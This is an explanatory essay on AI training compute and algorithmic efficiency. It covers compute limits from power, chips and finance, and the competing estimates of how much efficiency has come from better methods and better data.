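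The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers adapt the model for use. They increasingly do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. Until recently, most developers used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of using reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this figure is rough and varies with the test. In its illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on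 post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got something better. But larger models make every post-training experiment slower and more expensive, good training problems take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Chips were also scarce. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, You told Transformer, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

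GPT-5 is poor evidence that more compute had stopped helping. A better method had temporarily made a smaller final training run the best use of scarce hardware. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Grok 4 is stronger evidence against scaling, because xAI used more compute than its rivals and the model was not markedly better than theirs. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check the prediction because there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.

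The fivefold trend is also based on the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute.

### What reinforcement learning and inference buy

Developers can improve reasoning models by giving them more reinforcement learning, which costs money once, or by letting them write longer chains of reasoning, which costs money at every use. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using results from OpenAI's models. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

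Developers could manage the early increases in reinforcement learning because it started with so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a hundredfold increase doubles the total compute for training. The next hundredfold increase multiplies that total by about 50. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their pace of scaling for at most one or two years.

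Ord also tried to separate the two effects in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by comparing it with the model he took to be its starting point. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points. Reinforcement learning added 6 points with answers of the same length, and chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long added the other 28. On graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning added 9 points and longer reasoning added 15. Most of the improvement therefore requires more computation each time the model is used, although the training also taught the model to make use of the extra length.

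Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often more efficient for a task the model can already do. It objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last, and that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning, which has probably become more efficient since. Reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord's ratio is best read as describing the first reasoning models. His distinction between computing done once, in training, and computing repeated at every use still holds, so customers' use of models now competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

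### Power, chips and memory

Electric power will probably constrain single sites before it constrains the industry. If the largest site's power demand kept doubling every ten months from one gigawatt in late 2026, it would reach about 32 gigawatts by the end of 2030, whereas all the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts today. Developers would have to spread a training run over several sites long before demand reached that level. Supplying enough power to the whole industry looks less difficult so far. Builders can finish a gigawatt site in about two years, and OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, forecasts more than ten in 2027. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined power and other possible obstacles to scaling until 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome.

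Chip production sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. The leading developers can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. By You's calculation, their share reaches about 80% within five years if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three years, at the end of 2028. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the factories' output.

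That output depends on very few companies. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Memory is already scarce. The world's three main suppliers have unprecedented power over prices, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies cited in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Supply can still jump when a new generation of chips arrives. Measured by computing power, shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

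### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI finds that their capital spending grows about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%. On these trends, their spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle would already have reached that point, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, and Microsoft not until the third quarter of 2028. A company can keep building after that, but it must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity.

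Lenders have so far been willing to fund the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is good evidence for the next year or two, but the guarantors are suppliers who profit from the same expansion, so a fall in demand would hurt them and the borrowers together.

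The spending required becomes implausible soon afterwards. If capital spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and the industry then buys four times as much compute each year, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, to over $7 trillion in 2029. In You's view, growth like this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* forecasts that spending will level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The compute bought each year would then grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year, although the total stock would keep rising.

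### Delays within a run

Training proceeds in steps, and after each one the chips must exchange their results before they can start the next. If a step takes ten seconds of calculation and one second of exchange, ten times as many chips could cut the calculation to one second. But if the exchange still took a second, the chips would spend half their time waiting. Developers can give each step more data to keep the chips busy, but beyond some point the extra data improves the model little.

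If such delays were already serious, utilisation would be falling, but Epoch AI's small sample shows it rising slightly, and the comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* finds that it varied by less than a factor of two over six years. The comment attributes the lack of improvement to communication, which offset most of the gains from better engineering as clusters grew.

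Developers can't keep extending training runs to get more compute from the same chips. Hardware and methods improve so quickly that a run of more than about nine months is worse than a shorter one started later. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster, and adding them faster would make the delays worse.

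### CSET's 2022 warning

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in 2022 that a slowdown in the growth of compute "may have already begun". It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion in the data passing between processors. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three well enough to keep compute growing at the previous decade's rate.

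Whether growth has slowed depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. In 2018, OpenAI researchers measured a doubling in compute every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year, and the field has not kept that up. But CSET noted that a leading model of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of a famous one from 2012, which works out to 5.3-fold growth a year. Growth since 2020 has been about the same. By that measure, CSET's warning of a slowdown came too early, mainly because companies proved willing to spend far more than seemed likely in 2022.

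CSET's first two reasons have held up better than its timing, since money and chip supply are the limits most likely to slow growth before 2030. CSET also expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms as compute became harder to add. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, although it was also buying more hardware.

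## How gains in algorithmic efficiency are measured

Gains from better algorithms are harder to measure than gains from extra hardware because they have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. They estimate this saving by tracking one test score over time, fitting an equation to data from many models, or retraining a model without some of its improvements. Recent estimates for language models range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers don't all measure the same thing.

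### Following a fixed score

The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a test score and track how much training compute developers have needed to reach it over the years. A model counts only if it used less compute than every earlier model that reached the score. The rate of progress is the slope of a line through these models' compute, plotted over time on a logarithmic scale.

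Researchers had already made similar comparisons for other software. As Hernandez and Brown (2020) recount in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Katja Grace studied six domains in 2013, from chess to physics simulation, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, she estimated how much doubling the hardware improves a program's rating, then credited software with the rest of the improvement. She advised treating her results as optimistic, partly because progress may be fastest on problems that are easy to measure.

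Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, applied the idea to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They retrained later designs and counted the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much computation per pass, or 44 times less compute in total. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

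Small choices in method can change the measured gain substantially. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which networks reduce the size of their corrections during training, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. Measuring against a 2012 target also leaves out abilities that no network had in 2012. Hernandez and Brown thought these new capabilities probably made up a larger part of progress than the savings they could measure.

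In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same approach for language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten tests, then fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, training compute fell 16-fold a year. A mean weighted toward the lines he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

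The individual lines vary widely. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell twofold a year, but that estimate is based on only two models. For a score of 45, it fell 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than the best methods required, not because training had become many times more efficient in a week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another very large model, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

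Another difficulty is that a higher cost of use can offset some of the saving in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used an eleventh of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, so it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Scher estimates that completing it cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Scher doesn't consider this a serious problem, because running a model for one task is usually cheap.

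Scher's figures also describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable and can use distillation to learn from the model that reached it, while developers at the frontier have neither advantage. A high rate of catch-up means that abilities will spread quickly to organisations with less hardware, but the rate can't simply be inserted into the formula for effective compute at the frontier.

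### Fitting an equation to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, looked for a trend across 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had used very different amounts of compute. They measured performance by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from a known relationship between loss and size:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

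Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and a, b, α and β are constants. To account for better methods, they assumed that each parameter and each piece of data becomes more useful every year. They replaced N with N × e^(nt) and D with D × e^(dt), where t is the number of years since a reference date and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

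Fitting the equation to each model's loss, size, data and date gives n and d. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged them by how well they predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They summarised their results as a halving every eight to nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year, which later writers usually round to threefold. Epoch AI has since recalculated the confidence interval with updated data as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

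Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also used the equation to estimate how much of the improvement came from scale. They used Shapley values, a way of dividing credit between factors that work together. Suppose that loss falls from 4.0 to 2.2 when both scale and algorithms improve, to 2.5 with scale alone and to 3.5 with algorithms alone. Scale lowers the loss by 1.5 if it comes first and by 1.3 if it comes after the algorithms, so its credit is the average, 1.4. Algorithms get the remaining 0.4, or 22% of the total. For real models, they found that 60–95% of the gains came from scale and 5–40% from algorithms. Between a network from 2012 and GPT-3, scale accounted for 81%. The share of algorithms was highest for the earliest comparison, which ended in 2016.

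### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are also the source of an often-quoted claim that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient. The claim covers 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from 2014. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead dates the gain to 2012 to 2023, at 2.83-fold a year, but eleven years at that rate would give about 93,000-fold. A 22,000-fold gain at 2.83-fold a year takes 9.6 years, which fits a period from early 2014 to late 2023. Spreading the gain over eleven years gives only 2.5-fold a year.

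The figure is an extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly distort the result, because developers decide how far to scale up partly based on how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes improvements from the methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods let a developer succeed without much data, the fit overestimates it.

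Whitfill found a sign of the second error. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the exponent β, which governs how much extra data helps, is about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fitted value was about 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes that rate nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.13-fold.

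To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated models with a true gain of 45% a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods, the fitted estimate was 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. He cautions that the size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ, and that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

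A true rate as low as 1.13-fold seems unlikely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Still, Whitfill's objection applies to almost any attempt to infer progress from models that developers chose to build, and no one can tell from the data how large the bias is.

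### Separating scale from method

One way to reduce the bias is to measure the effect of compute on models built with the same recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models shared algorithms and data but differed in size, so better methods could not pass for the effect of scale. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A given capability therefore needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute each year.

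The weak point is k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a gain of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why. Across the three families, the uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. As a check, the researchers also tracked fixed levels of capability, much as Scher did, and got a median of tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold.

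Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon instead of a test score. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that rate, 3.3-fold annual growth in the horizon requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. If actual compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the remaining 3.3-fold growth in effective compute must have come from better methods.

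That calculation uses rounded figures. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold, and Epoch AI lists it as threefold. The estimate includes some of the benefit of post-training and concerns an ability closer to paid work than predicting text is, but it uses two model families to represent the whole industry.

### Retraining with components removed

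An experiment avoids the problem of developers' choices because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern language model until it reached a chosen loss and recorded the compute. They then replaced one component, such as the part that keeps track of word order, with an older version and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The second amount divided by the first is the component's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 1.5 means that the older version needs 1.5 times as much compute, so the newer one saves a third. Most single components had gains of less than two.

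These gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues changed all the components together, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate gains. One likely reason is that different improvements partly solve the same problem, so the second adds less once the first is in place. Estimates of past progress that combine gains from separate experiments will therefore tend to be too high.

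The results also depend on tuning. Every version of a model has settings, such as how much it is adjusted after each error, and an old method may look worse than it is because nobody has found the right ones. For today's standard type of language model, better settings almost closed the gap between a simple training procedure called stochastic gradient descent and its replacement, Adam. Researchers had long thought the simpler procedure was inherently inferior. Thorough tuning is practical only for small models, and those in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Their size matters because the team found that some gains grow with scale. Experiments can also test only the improvements that researchers outside the companies know about.

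### Missing post-training and tuning to tests

None of these estimates fully covers post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied only pre-training, so their estimate leaves out gains from post-training methods that make a model much better at mathematics or programming. Scher's scores include those gains, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used to achieve them, which makes methods look more efficient than they are. He believes the missing compute is less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of his models. That would make the error small, but it would grow as developers used more compute for reinforcement learning.

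Anthropic has put progress in post-training alone at threefold a year, though it called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. If that multiplied with threefold progress in pre-training, the total would be ninefold a year. But the experiments with single components give reason not to assume that gains multiply.

Tuning models to tests makes progress look faster than it is. Once a test becomes popular, developers train for it, and some of its questions may end up in the training data. A newer model can then match an older one's score with less compute without being as useful in practice. Scher accepts that his index also favours recent models because it includes tasks that use software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do two years earlier. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, raised the problem of tuning in a discussion of Scher's results.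 He said that estimates from pre-training loss avoid it, though they miss gains from post-training. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, he predicted that the compute needed for one fixed score would fall about 13-fold, while Scher predicted 20-fold.

### Which input has contributed more

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and called it "pretty shoddy". His best guess for the efficiency gain across all of training, including post-training and better data, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He still thought a gain of several times a year was likely, because quite different approaches all supported that conclusion.

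Some of the agreement between estimates is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving with two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on falling prices. But prices reflect the cost of running finished models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

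These rates determine how much of the growth in effective compute comes from methods. If compute grows by a factor c each year and methods improve by a factor g, the share due to methods is

ln g / (ln g + ln c)

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for training compute. If methods improve threefold a year, they account for 44% of the combined growth, measured in natural logarithms (1.10 / (1.10 + 1.41)). If they improve tenfold, they account for 62% (2.30 / (2.30 + 1.41)).

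| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Equation fitted to loss | 3× | 1.5–64× | 44% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× | 47% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined test scores | 6× | 1–50× | 56% |
| Anson Ho | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× | 62% |
| Scher | Judgement on catch-up | 20× | 2–200× | 68% |

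Methods contribute more than hardware only if they improve more than 4.1-fold a year. Every range in the table includes values above and below 4.1, so the evidence doesn't establish which has contributed more. The threshold rises to fivefold if compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds for the largest language models since 2020.

The balance between compute and methods may also have shifted over time. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The compute itself grew 300,000-fold, which leaves a 25-fold gain from methods, or about 20% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The larger shares in the table partly reflect slower growth in compute since then. They are also based on the assumption that methods would have improved just as much if compute had not grown. If some gains depend on scale, part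 of the share attributed to methods is due to hardware.

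## What the measured gains consist of

Language models have changed less in design than efficiency gains of several times a year would suggest. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two models don't look very different as algorithms. He considers two explanations plausible. A few inventions may save more compute as training runs get larger, so that their measured value keeps rising even though the inventions stay the same. Much of the improvement may also come from better training data.

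### Small improvements to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the 22,000-fold gain to individual inventions. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many earlier models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one piece at a time and keep selected information in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each piece of text directly with the earlier pieces, so it doesn't have to fit everything it has read into such a memory.

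Most later changes to the Transformer save little compute. In small models, a newer way of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient, and a newer formula for the output of the network's units added 17%. The largest single gain, 87%, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. Gundlach and colleagues then reversed four such changes at once to make a "retro" Transformer. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, 1.33-fold instead of 3.55-fold. They suggest that an old component works worse among modern ones than in its original setting.

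Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave the 7.9-fold gain described earlier. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and a design called mixture of experts brings the total to about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the gain to be explained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Those experiments used very little compute, which would not matter if every invention saved the same factor at every scale. To find out whether the Transformer does, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and plotted loss against compute. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that remains at any scale, they fitted these curves:

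Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Because the exponents differ slightly, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. It was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The retro and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the later changes appear to reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at any scale.

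Another improvement that depends on scale is how developers divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had worked with small models, for which the two rules give similar results. In larger runs, the older rule produces models that are too big for their training data, so correcting it saves more compute.

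Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

This is 6.5 times less than 22,000. Ho and others have quoted totals above 20,000-fold, extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, from an earlier version of the paper. The current total is much lower, but both versions attribute most of the gain to the same two changes.

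The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest LSTM used about half that. The 2023 figure is around 100,000 times higher. If the true gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better settings for large LSTMs, which few researchers have looked for, could also narrow the gap. The finding that two inventions account for most of the gain holds throughout that range, so it is more reliable than the total.

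Developers with little compute would have benefited much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient, compared with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

The rebalancing figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, which nobody has established for many models.

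### How the baseline changes the rate

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers. These use only a few parts of the network for each piece of text, while ordinary, or "dense", Transformers use all of them. Each model in the series gets more compute than the last, but all use the same method.

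The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute. If the first model were 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, the next three would be 163, 266 and 433 times as efficient. Relative to dense Transformers, every model in the series is twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, but in the first, the A in the formula for effective compute rises only because C does. A forecaster who took the 63% as a rate of invention would wrongly expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing.

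The finding of zero progress against dense Transformers assumes that mixture of experts always saves a factor of two in compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers that contradict this. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the series would show some progress against dense Transformers too. That would weaken this example but make scale-dependence more important, because mixture of experts would be another invention whose value rises with the size of the training run.

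It is less clear how far this problem distorts the estimates from fitted equations. Models released after 2018 vary in both date and compute, so if later models do no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good fit should in principle show no progress. A reader who made this point in a discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* conceded that the results are very noisy, because date and compute rise together so closely in the data.

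Some recent progress is also hard to explain by scale-dependence. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought considers this likely but knows of no experiment that has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

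### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, though their designs are nearly identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and test-like questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure internet forums, but nobody tests for that. Companies also pay heavily for data. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

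The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had more data and newer training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han, whose results Gundlach and colleagues cite, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly known recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, or corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest corpus contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest contained pages that a trained program had picked as useful from a much larger crawl of the web. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They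 also trained selected combinations with different amounts of compute to measure how much compute the newer ones saved. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

They concluded that the two gains were mostly independent. If so, changing both should multiply efficiency by about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But when they compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Even the top of their error range, 1.65-fold a year, gives about 20-fold.

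They had inferred from the test scores in the grid that the two gains were independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variation. Such a model can fit well just because some corpora are much better than others, and it can still overestimate how well the newest recipe does on the newest corpus. The grid also had only one run per combination. The direct comparison is better evidence about the combined saving, and it indicates that the two gains overlap considerably.

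Because of this overlap, the gain attributed to each change depends on which comes first. Better data gives a 12-fold gain if it comes first but only about a fourfold gain if the new recipe is already in place. The recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain on its own and a 1.25-fold gain after the data improves. The 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains therefore can't both be counted in full. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as Shapley values do, attributes about 72% of the gain to data and 28% to recipes.

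### Reconciling the two explanations

These results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they appear to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is a Transformer, so their experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and tested how well they predicted more of it, so their experiment captures almost nothing that better data could contribute. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has stressed that they measured loss, not performance on tasks, and denies that the paper attributes its unexplained remainder to data.

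Models score higher on tests that resemble their training data. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on a corpus called the Pile did worse than those trained on the older and smaller Reddit-based one. The Pile contains patents, legal opinions and computer code, which are little help with general multiple-choice questions. The measured quality of data therefore depends on the tests used, and a different set could have changed the 12-fold figure substantially.

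The gains from filtering data may also shrink as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by how well they suited a set of tests and varied how many to keep. With little compute, keeping the top 3% worked best. The best share rose with compute, and the fitted trend predicts that at 10²³ FLOP it would be 10% for one collection and 30% for another. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that with enough compute, not filtering at all can work best.

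One reason is that strict filtering leaves too little text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion pieces of text and wants to train on 15 trillion. Keeping only the best tenth would mean going through the same text 15 times, but earlier research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found diminishing returns after about four passes. A larger model can also learn from mediocre text without losing as much capacity for better material. Patel and Han's runs used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, so their 12-fold gain is probably a poor guide to what the same filtering would achieve in the largest runs.

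### Distillation and synthetic data

Besides selecting data, developers use models to write it, as in distillation. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT with only 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. But as Ho points out, such calculations usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer who had to train both models would save no compute.

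Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. One reader objected that distillation should lower costs only once, when developers start using it. Byrnes answered that the larger models keep improving. In a hypothetical example, a developer might need a model with 100 billion parameters to capture a certain level of ability from an older large model, but only 40 billion with a newer one. Better frontier models can therefore make small models cheaper without new distillation methods.

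The boundary between data and algorithms is unclear in reinforcement learning. The problems that people write for it would be of little use without the learning method, and the method needs problems, so there is no clear answer to which contributed more.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the nanochat check

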